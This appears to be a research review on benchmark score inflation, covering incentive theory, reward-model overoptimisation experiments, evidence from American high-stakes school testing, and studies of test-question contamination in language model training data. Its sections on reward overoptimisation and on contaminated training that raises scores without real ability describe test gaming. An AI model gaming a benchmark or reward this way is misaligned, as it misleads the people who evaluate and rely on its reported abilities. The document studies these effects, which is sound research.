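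In an invented example, a developer puts effort m into skills that a benchmark measures and effort u into skills that it doesn't, at a total cost of ½m² + ½u² + ½mu. If each unit of effort brings the developer a benefit of 1, the best choice is m = u = 0.67. If publicity around the benchmark raises the benefit of each unit of m to 2, the best choice becomes m = 2 and u = 0. Users who value both kinds of skill equally then get 2 units instead of 1.33. Users who value the unmeasured skills three times as much as the measured ones get less, with their weighted total falling from 2.67 to 2. So a developer can honestly improve everything the benchmark measures and still make the product worse for some users.

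In the multitask model the measured work is useful in itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add effort that raises the measurement and nothing else. Their student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher sees only the two marks. Studying raises both marks, while each form of cheating raises one. The teacher can choose weights for the marks that make studying the best use of all the student's effort exactly when

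(effect of studying on the test / effect of cheating on the test) + (effect of studying on homework / effect of copying on homework) ≥ 1

Suppose a unit of effort spent studying adds 2 marks to each of two pieces of work, and a unit spent cheating adds 3 marks to only one of them. Cheating is the faster way to raise either mark alone, but studying adds 4 to the total, so a grade that weights the two marks equally still makes the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any grading scheme that never penalises a higher mark can make the student study, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

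The same reasoning suggests that a buyer should judge developers on several different benchmarks. If drilling for one benchmark is three times as effective as general training, each benchmark adds 1/3 to the sum, so it takes three to reach 1. That assumes each kind of drilling helps on only one benchmark, which is doubtful if all three use multiple-choice questions. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows these exchange rates. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes a different assumption, that agents fully understand the rule used to judge them.

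### Gaming and improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper belongs to strategic classification, the study of what happens when people adapt to a rule that sorts or scores them. Early work treated almost all adaptation as a nuisance. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes gaming as methods that break no rules but give someone "an unintended advantage". That definition depends on what the rule's designer intended, so we can't use it to tell whether the person improved.

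Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by its effect. If f is the rule and Y the outcome that the evaluator cares about, then

improvement from f = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y]

The rule encourages improvement if this is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Their example is a software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more, which improves them if contributing makes people better engineers. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the applicants look better without having improved.

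Models that score well at fixing bugs may also be good at designing software. Perhaps general programming skill produces both, in which case training a model to fix bugs won't improve its designs. Or perhaps fixing bugs builds skills that design also needs. Both explanations predict the same correlation among existing models, so testing them requires training a model to fix bugs and checking whether its designs improve.

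Miller and colleagues show that a scoring rule can encourage improvement even if it measures only a symptom of skill and not a cause of the desired outcome, provided that improving the skill and symptom together takes less effort than faking the symptom. They credit Holmström and Milgrom with this idea, which economists call complementarity. A benchmark with varied and unpredictable items may meet this condition, because becoming capable may take less effort than finding a trick to pass it. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. A benchmark maker who wants training for the test to make models better therefore has to know, or guess correctly, where the ability comes from.

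### Where the true reward turns down

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how a goal and its proxy diverge as optimisation increases. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model. Checking the results against human preferences would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

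They optimised in two ways. With best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. With reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold reward R, set to 0 for the original model, followed

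R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases the true reward rises at first and later falls. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the formulas hold that far, the true reward is back at its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Beyond that, the optimised model is worse than the one the researchers started with.

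Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher true rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

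Regressional error can't explain the downturn in true reward, because when the error is independent and normal, true reward always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

The gold model was itself a proxy for human preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between the two. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. A benchmark scored against correct answers should suffer less from false extrapolation than a learned reward model, which is another reason not to apply their numbers to such a benchmark.

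Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with newer models, including a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They asked how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified setting where the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws, they prove that

true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

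where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K the KL divergence from the original model, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, this ceiling stops rising, and further optimisation risks fitting the proxy's mistakes.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the highest true reward grew roughly in line with √log M as M went from 600 to 300,000. Multiplying the data by 500 raises √log M by only 40%. The fit was very close when the gold model's choices had no noise (R² of 0.97 to 0.99) and slightly looser when they did (about 0.95 to 0.96). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The experiments reweighted or selected answers that a fixed model had already written, and Aouad and colleagues leave actual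 training and human preferences to later work.

### Partial, zero and negative gains

Whether a higher score brings a real gain depends on which assumptions hold:

| Assumption | Real gain |
| --- | --- |
| A buyer chooses among existing models, and error is normal and independent of ability | A constant fraction of the difference in scores |
| A buyer chooses among existing models, and error is independent of ability but heavy-tailed | Close to zero at extreme scores |
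| A developer raises the score by a route that bypasses ability, such as a leaked answer key | Zero |
| Work on measured skills displaces work on unmeasured ones | Positive, zero or negative, depending on how much the unmeasured skills matter |
| Optimisation continues beyond the range where the proxy follows the goal | Positive up to a peak, then smaller, and eventually negative |

Theory alone doesn't establish which assumptions fit a given benchmark. A ten-point gain on Sums-100 is compatible with every row of the table. Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had a gold score for every answer, and nobody has a gold score for ability at mathematics or programming. Even the simplest correction, halving the score, requires knowing how much of the variation between models is error. Estimating that share takes a second test of the same models, one that doesn't share the first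 test's errors. If the same leaked questions appear in both tests, the scores will agree and the error will be mistaken for ability.

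## Evidence from school testing

Many American states and school districts made their tests high-stakes by attaching consequences for pupils, teachers or schools to the results. Scores then rose so much that in the late 1980s John Jacob Cannell found almost every state reporting that its pupils were above the national average. Old norms could explain part of this, because the "average" came from pupils who had taken the test years earlier. A second test is needed to separate real gains from error, and American education researchers began giving pupils one around 1990.

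Researchers checked how much of the rise was real by comparing it with results on a low-stakes mathematics test, which nobody had much reason to prepare for. Pupils who have learned more mathematics should do better on both tests.

### A district that changed tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores are grade equivalents, so 3.7 is the level of an average pupil seven months into third grade, when the district tested. These are the results for the median school:

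| Test and year | Mathematics | Reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old test, 1986, its last year as the official test | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test, given again by the researchers in 1990 | 3.83 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed, partly because the new test had harder norms. They recovered within three years, but by then pupils did four months worse on the old test than third-graders had in 1986. On comparable norms, the typical school in 1990 was about six months further ahead on the new test, which was the one that counted, than on the old one. Among pupils who took both, the median pupil scored at the 67th national percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one. The reading results are less clear, since scores on the new test hardly recovered and the typical school did about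 equally well on both tests in 1990.

Lack of effort on a test that didn't count probably didn't cause the gap. A few weeks after the official test, the researchers gave 136 pupils a parallel form of the new mathematics test, with different questions in the same style. The median was 4.8, against 4.9 on the official test, although practice from the first sitting may have hidden a small effect of low effort.

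The results on the parallel form also suggest that pupils had become good at questions of that kind, rather than memorising particular ones. A new test in the same style would therefore not have revealed the inflation, just as new problems of the same eight kinds would not reveal it after targeted training for Sums-100.

The 1986 scores were high-stakes too, and probably inflated, so the four-month fall is weak evidence that pupils knew less mathematics than before. We also can't tell how much of the rise from 1987 to 1990 was real, because the researchers didn't give the old test in 1987.

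Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, complains in *Source of Lake Wobegon* (Nonpartisan Education Review) that the district and its tests are anonymous. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, published in the same journal, Phelps argues that the district's test had no real stakes. If he is right, the gap between the tests remains, but formal rewards and penalties can't have caused it.

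### Kentucky and Texas

Later studies compared statewide tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences for schools. Outsiders choose which schools take it. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover more of the subject.

Scores on Kentucky's own test, KIRIS, rose in every subject, most in reading and mathematics, according to White's *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (1997). RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, examined whether pupils had really learned more. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that researchers found substantially larger gains on KIRIS than on NAEP.

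Some of Kentucky's improvement was probably real, though. Its fourth-grade NAEP reading score rose between 1994 and 1998, and critics suspected that it rose only because the state had excluded more pupils with disabilities. A researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported (Hoff, 1999, *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*).

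*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reports gains as effect sizes, the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of scores. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders in Texas gained 0.31 in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP, a transfer ratio of about 0.4. But white pupils also improved nationwide, and the Texas gain on NAEP was only 0.08 larger than the national one. If only that excess came from the state's policies, the ratio is about 0.26. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test, but their NAEP gain of 0.15 was no larger than the national one.

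Fourth-grade mathematics was the exception. Texas pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national trend, but they gained much more on the state test over a similar period.

Using effect sizes matters because pass rates can mislead. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, warn that comparisons of trends often depend on each test's pass mark. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pupil improves by 0.2 standard deviations, the pass rate rises by eight percentage points, from 50% to 58%, when the pass mark is at the old average, but by only 1.3 points when it is two standard deviations higher. For the same reason, the same improvement in an AI model can produce gains of different sizes on two benchmarks of different difficulty.

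Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on another mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. The correlation between school averages on the same two tests was 0.02, even though school averages on the researchers' three tests correlated with one another at 0.71 or more.

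Differences in preparation might explain this. Pupils in the same school get the same preparation, so the better ones still score higher, but schools may prepare pupils so differently that average scores no longer reflect ability. If AI developers differ in the same way, a benchmark could rank each developer's own models correctly but be a poor way to compare models from different developers. This explanation is tentative because there were only 20 schools and they don't represent the state. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from that part of their study.

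### Chicago's sudden change of stakes

Chicago is a better case for studying causes because it raised the stakes of a test its pupils were already taking, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. From 1996–97, third-, sixth- and eighth-graders had to reach a minimum score or repeat the year, and staff at the weakest schools could lose their jobs. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) used records of individual pupils to predict what scores would have been without the policy. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. Scores in comparable cities stayed roughly flat.

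Pupils also took a state test, which had no comparable consequences. Chicago's scores on it were already rising before the policy, and Jacob found no matching jump afterwards. In the published version of the study (2005), this finding applies only to younger pupils.

Jacob then compared answers to identical Iowa questions before and after the policy. Pupils improved by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematics, such as computation, and by 1.7 on more complex skills, such as word problems. In reading, they improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the test and 6.7 on the last, which suggests that they kept trying for longer. He estimated that random guessing could explain at most 10–15% of the gains.

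Jacob doesn't conclude that the gains were worthless. Over the whole decade, Chicago improved about equally on both tests, and the case that scores were inflated depends on comparing each test with its earlier trend. The tests also differ in content, and pupils may have stopped trying on the state test once only the other test counted. In Education Next, Jacob quotes Koretz as saying that mastery of a test's sample of questions "is of no interest" unless it shows mastery of the wider subject. Jacob replies that a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something important. Both can be right, because learning to add fractions can be important without showing mastery of mathematics as a whole.

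### Kinds of test preparation

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, classify test preparation by its likely effect on the validity of gains. The usual range runs from teaching more to cheating, and each kind has a rough counterpart in AI:

| Preparation | Likely gain on another test of the subject | Nearest AI counterpart |
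| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching more, or better | Large | More or better training material across the whole subject |
| Reallocating effort to tested material | Partial, with possible losses elsewhere | Shifting the training mixture towards the benchmark's kinds of problem |
| Coaching on question styles and test-taking | Little | Tuning to the answer format |
| Cheating | None | Training on the test items, though often by accident |

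Reallocation is the least obvious source of inflation because the pupils do learn what the test covers. Suppose a subject has 100 topics, 40 of them on the test, and a class knows 24 of the tested topics and 36 of the other 60. The teacher moves lessons towards the test, and the class ends up knowing 32 tested topics and 28 of the others. Its score rises from 60% to 80%, but it still knows 60 topics in total. The change is an improvement if the topics it gained matter more than the ones it lost, but if all topics matter equally, the whole 20-point gain is inflation.

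Teachers reallocate effort, as the multitask model predicts. Koretz and Barron's survey, which Jacob cites, found that Kentucky teachers moved mathematics and science lessons into the grades where the state tested those subjects. In Chicago, gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which didn't count.

Texas made coaching easy by publishing each year's questions and then using a similar format the next year. A little coaching can make a score more accurate, since pupils who don't understand the instructions will score below their ability. Once pupils know the format, practicing it further mostly inflates their scores.

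Cheating doesn't teach pupils anything they can use on another test. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found that classroom cheating in Chicago increased substantially under the city's high-stakes testing policy, but could explain only a very small part of the gains in test scores.

Schools can also raise an average by changing who takes the test. The share of Chicago pupils in special education, many of whom didn't count towards the results, rose from 11.6% to 13.9%. Excluding pupils is more like a developer choosing among its attempts than like teaching.

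### Tests worth teaching to

Education researchers call the effect of a test on teaching and learning washback. It can be good if preparing for the test amounts to following a good curriculum. For example, practising for a typing test is practising typing. But washback is sometimes harmful. Lorrie Shepard explains in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers didn't spend time on more advanced thinking. This is an argument against bad tests, and reformers concluded that better ones would improve teaching.

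Kentucky tried this with a test that relied heavily on written answers and used few multiple-choice questions. FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program* rated it among the best in the country, yet scores on it still rose much faster than scores on NAEP. According to Education Week (2001), the state had replaced the test by 1998 with one that gave less weight to practical tasks, which had made accurate measurement difficult. Heiner's proposal to build AI benchmarks worth optimising could have the same problem. Realistic tasks may improve what people train for, but they don't guarantee that the score stays accurate.

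The evidence that accountability produces real learning is mixed. Jacob's review of earlier work lists modest gains in South Carolina, few benefits in Dallas and no gain relative to the state average in Charlotte-Mecklenburg. Two studies by Audrey Amrein and David Berliner found no solid evidence of gains. Loveless (2005) describes the criticism that these studies compared states that had high-stakes tests with national averages, when a comparison with states that lacked such tests would have given a clearer contrast.

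*The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* argues that a single test can't do a good job of both measuring pupils and judging their teachers. Test makers keep questions similar from year to year so that results can be compared fairly, but this also makes the tests easy to coach for. The paper proposes using a separate test for each purpose.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

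An AI evaluator can reuse the two-test design by comparing a model's gain on a heavily advertised benchmark with its gain on an obscure test meant to measure the same ability. A much smaller gain on the obscure test suggests that the benchmark gain is inflated, if the two tests do cover the same ability. Matching the tests was already a problem in Texas and Chicago.

Keeping the second test low-stakes is harder in AI. NAEP doesn't publish scores for individual schools, so no school can improve its reputation by preparing for it. An AI test usually has to score named models, which gives their developers a reason to train for it.

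Models can also store far more of a test than pupils can. In the 1991 district, typical pupils were ahead by about six months of schooling on the test that counted. A model with a stored answer key can get full marks without any of the ability being tested. Memorised questions seem to have contributed little in that district, but an evaluator can't assume the same of a model.

In other respects, models are easier to study. The school day is fixed, so a teacher who adds drills must cut something else, while a developer with enough money can add practice for a benchmark without removing other training. Students may also get bored before the last question. This is not an obvious problem for a model, although a limit on reply length could lower its score in a similar way.

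The greatest advantage of studying AI models is that researchers can train one copy of a model with the test questions and another without them, then measure the difference. Researchers can't make this comparison with a child, so Koretz, Klein and Jacob had to infer the causes of score inflation largely from patterns in the scores.

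## Experiments that put test questions into training data

In the basic experiment, researchers train two copies of a model on the same data, except that they add a benchmark's test questions to one copy's data. They call that copy contaminated and the other clean. If the contaminated copy scores higher on the benchmark by more than chance would explain, exposure to the questions caused the gain.

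Researchers can compare the copies on three sets of questions to find out what kind of gain it is. The contaminated copy can do better on the exposed questions just by recalling answers. It has no answers to recall for unexposed questions from the same benchmark, so a gain there means it learned something about that type of question. A gain on a different test of the same ability suggests it learned something more general.

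Researchers can use less compute by training only the contaminated copy, with part of the benchmark in its training data, and comparing its accuracy on the included and excluded questions. This works only if training on the included questions doesn't help the model answer the others, which isn't always true.

Early experiments mostly looked at the exposed questions. In 2022 Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz put test items into the training data of BERT, a small language model, and distinguished whether it could reproduce them from whether it could exploit them after fine-tuning. Shuo Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on paraphrased or translated test questions also raises scores. A 2025 study of machine translation found that contamination could add about 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality.

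### Dose, model size and timing

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used the cheaper design. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They kept 10,000 questions out of training and inserted others at random points, between 4 and 144 times each. The models had up to 1.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla after the model that popularised it. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

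| Parameters | Questions not in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions added about 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest's. When models of different sizes trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the gains differed more, at 5 points for the smallest and 20 for the largest.

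Training on more clean data reduces the gain from seeing test questions. When the smallest model trained on 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of a question no longer made a measurable difference. In another run, the researchers inserted the questions early, then trained the model on five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text. By the end, it had lost its advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. They also added four copies of some benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing its normal training for 13% of the remaining schedule removed 87% of that gain, leaving about two points.

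Other experiments also found that the advantage fades. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the contamination test while training a 1-billion-parameter model, which almost completely forgot minor contamination. *Hubble* (2025) reports that models remember text inserted early in training less well than text inserted late. Repetition slows the forgetting, as *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found when an attacker tried to identify which pictures an image classifier had trained on. Pictures the classifier had seen ten times were easier to identify after nearly 20,000 further training steps than pictures it had seen once were after 200.

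The evidence on model size is less consistent. That study found little effect of size on forgetting, while *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger language models permanently retain more of a batch of text they saw earlier.

The number of copies needed also depends on the kind of answer the test requires. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but about a hundred raised them to near the maximum. For the largest model, a hundred copies made up about 2% of the training text. Bordt and colleagues' model of almost the same size had gained 11 points from only four copies, but on questions with short answers to choose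 from. A model needs only a slight preference for the right answer to choose it, but must get a long series of tokens right to recite a solution. Accordingly, when Schaeffer and colleagues made the models choose their words more randomly, accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and by a factor of about 2 in lightly contaminated ones.

The researchers also reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers in them, and accuracy fell to practically zero at every dose they checked. They conclude that the gains were memorisation, which is clearly right for these models. But the clean models also scored practically zero, and a model this small may be unable to learn competition mathematics from any material. The result therefore doesn't show whether a more capable model would learn something useful from leaked problems.

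### An advantage that fades and returns

Developers rarely release a model straight after pre-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) therefore studied how the later stages of training affect a model that has already seen leaked test questions.

The researchers started from four published models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and continued pre-training each on 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. For the contaminated version of each model, they inserted the test questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, five times each into the first 2 billion tokens. The remaining 23 billion tokens were clean, so the contaminated models could forget the questions during the rest of training.

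On the exposed tests, the contaminated Qwen2.5-1.5B scored much higher than its uncontaminated counterpart during the exposure, especially on MBPP. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the two scored about the same, and the other models also showed little or no consistent gap. An evaluator who looked only at these results would conclude that the leak no longer mattered.

The researchers then trained the clean and contaminated copies further on the benchmarks' own training questions, which didn't include any test items. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in one version and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, in the other. With GRPO, the model wrote sixteen answers to each mathematics problem, and a program scored them for correctness and format.

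The advantage came back after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so training on clean text had hidden the leaked information without erasing it. The contaminated copy's lead on the exposed tests reached four points in the smallest model, and it was more than two points in every case except the smallest model on GSM8K after fine-tuning. In the larger models, fine-tuning brought back a bigger advantage than reinforcement learning did.

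These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. By the paper's own formula, if both copies score around 50% on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test questions, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±3.8 points. That interval is probably too wide, because both copies answer the same questions and some of the chance variation cancels out. But it leaves out the differences that would appear even between two clean copies trained with different random seeds. The best support for the finding is that nearly all the gaps favoured the contaminated copies.

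Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effect of fine-tuning on the MATH training set depended on how many copies of the test set a model had trained on. With fewer than ten copies, fine-tuning made models better at predicting the test solutions, which fits Kocyigit and Yildirim's result, since they used only five. Heavily contaminated models got worse at predicting the test solutions, but mostly got better at new problems with changed numbers. Although they seemed to decline, they were learning some mathematics while losing the stored solutions.

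### Transfer after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Kocyigit and Yildirim also gave both copies a related test that they hadn't leaked, to find out whether the returning advantage was real improvement. They used GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, for programming.

After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated copies gained an extra advantage only on the exposed tests. After reinforcement learning they also gained one on the related tests, though a smaller one. The paper measures the difference for mathematics as

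d = ΔM₁ − ΔM₂

ΔMₖ = Mₖ(contaminated copy) − Mₖ(clean copy)

where M₁ is the score on GSM8K and M₂ the score on GSMPlus, for the same model and the same kind of later training. Suppose the contaminated copy scores 64% on GSM8K against the clean copy's 60%, and 41% on GSMPlus against 40%. Then d = 4 − 1 = 3 points, and the transfer ratio is 1/4. The ratio is still needed, because d is also zero when exposure has no effect on either test.

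In the larger models, d was higher after supervised fine-tuning and lower after reinforcement learning, dropping below zero. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that larger models trained by reinforcement learning turn leaked questions into more general skill. The evidence is only suggestive, because four models from two families are too few to extrapolate from.

It also depends on GSMPlus being a fair test of transfer. GSMPlus consists of GSM8K problems with adversarial edits, which are changes meant to make a model fail. If an edit changes only the wording, the new problem is a semantic duplicate of one in the contaminated copy's training data, and the memorized answer is still right. If an edit changes the numbers, the memorized answer is wrong but the memorized method still works. A higher GSMPlus score is therefore poor evidence that a model has become better at school mathematics in general,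 since it may have improved only on these particular problems.

The lack of a gain after fine-tuning is more informative. A copy of the model that had learned how to solve the leaked problems should have done better on edited versions of them, unless remembered wrong answers cancelled out the benefit. HumanEval scores are better evidence of transfer after reinforcement learning because HumanEval's tasks aren't edited versions of MBPP tasks, although the two tests differ in difficulty.

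Even if the gains on related tests are real, they may have little to do with the leaked questions being test questions. The contaminated copies trained on extra problems of good quality, in exactly the format of the later evaluation, and Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that this explains the wider gain. Training a third copy on the same number of new problems in the same format could show whether they are right. If it improved as much on the related tests, the leaked questions would have served as ordinary practice material.

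### Semantic duplicates in real training data

In these experiments, researchers chose how much test material to put into the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) first searched for existing leaks in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers have published. They looked for semantic duplicates of test questions, and call training on such duplicates "soft contamination".

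The researchers searched a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all the later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total, for duplicates of test questions from four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (competitive programming), ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) and MuSR (long murder mysteries with two suspects). A program turned each passage and each test question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the lists were. A language model then judged whether the closest passages were duplicates, and a stronger model checked the pairs it had accepted.

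Every MBPP task and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among their hundred closest passages. The search found none for MuSR. The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, a problem the Olmo team has since fixed. Developers normally filter out test questions by looking for matching strings of text, but no single standard filter caught more than 6.5% of the confirmed semantic duplicates.

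Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because they sampled little of the pre-training text and their judge missed some duplicates. But counting every problem with at least one match among a hundred passages can also overstate duplication. If just 1% of non-duplicates were wrongly accepted, about 63% of problems would have a false match. The researchers checked 190 pairs by hand, too few to rule out that error rate. Looking only at the closest passage is safer, and that passage was a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP tasks and 28% of CodeForces problems.

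Many of these duplicates are also problems that a programmer ought to study. One MBPP task asks for the greatest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string. Its match in the training data asks for the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. The two tasks are worded differently, but the same well-known algorithm solves both. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the problems were likewise different but the algorithm was identical. A student who solved one problem after studying the other would have learned something, so semantic duplicates in the training data don't prove that a score is inflated.

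### Gains on the unexposed half

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They used either the exact questions or semantic duplicates that they had generated, along with worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The related tests were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. These are the main results, in per cent, with the simplest kind of semantic duplicate for each benchmark:

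| Benchmark | Training material | Exposed half | Unexposed half | Related test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR | None (66.0 before) | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None (36.9 before) | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
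| MBPP | None (46.4 before) | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both the exposed and unexposed halves. Memorised answers can't explain the gain on the unexposed half, for which the training material was just practice on other mysteries of the same type, with good worked solutions. When the researchers used solutions by a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy rose to about 82% instead of 87%, which also suggests that the trained model was learning a way of solving mysteries.

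Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it reaches unexposed items in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Targeted training that transfers poorly would produce this pattern. Keeping half of a benchmark secret therefore doesn't protect its scores from this kind of inflation, just as a parallel form of the test didn't reveal the inflation in Koretz's school district. The simpler design, which compares exposed with unexposed questions in a single model, can also miss it. On MuSR that comparison would have shown almost no effect, although training had raised scores on both halves by 20 points.

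Results differed on the other benchmarks. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mainly on the exposed half, while semantic duplicates helped about equally on both, perhaps because the model learns more from varied solutions than from repeated ones. The 7-point rise on the unexposed half is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy to about 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that benchmark, so the "unexposed" half included questions the model had already seen.

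As a check, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on passages that were similar to the test questions but not duplicates. This didn't noticeably improve any of the three scores, so training on similar topics isn't enough to raise them. The check is weak for MuSR because the data contained no problems like MuSR's.

### Contamination at a natural rate

Half a benchmark is a large dose, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to imitate a natural one. Among the 0.1% of passages closest to each MBPP task, about 40% were semantic duplicates, which gives

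0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 duplicates of each test question per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples. For the contaminated version they replaced 500 of these with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the accuracies on the other 125 mysteries were, in per cent:

| Model | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
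| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain, because there was no gain halfway through training and part of the final gap came from the clean version getting worse.

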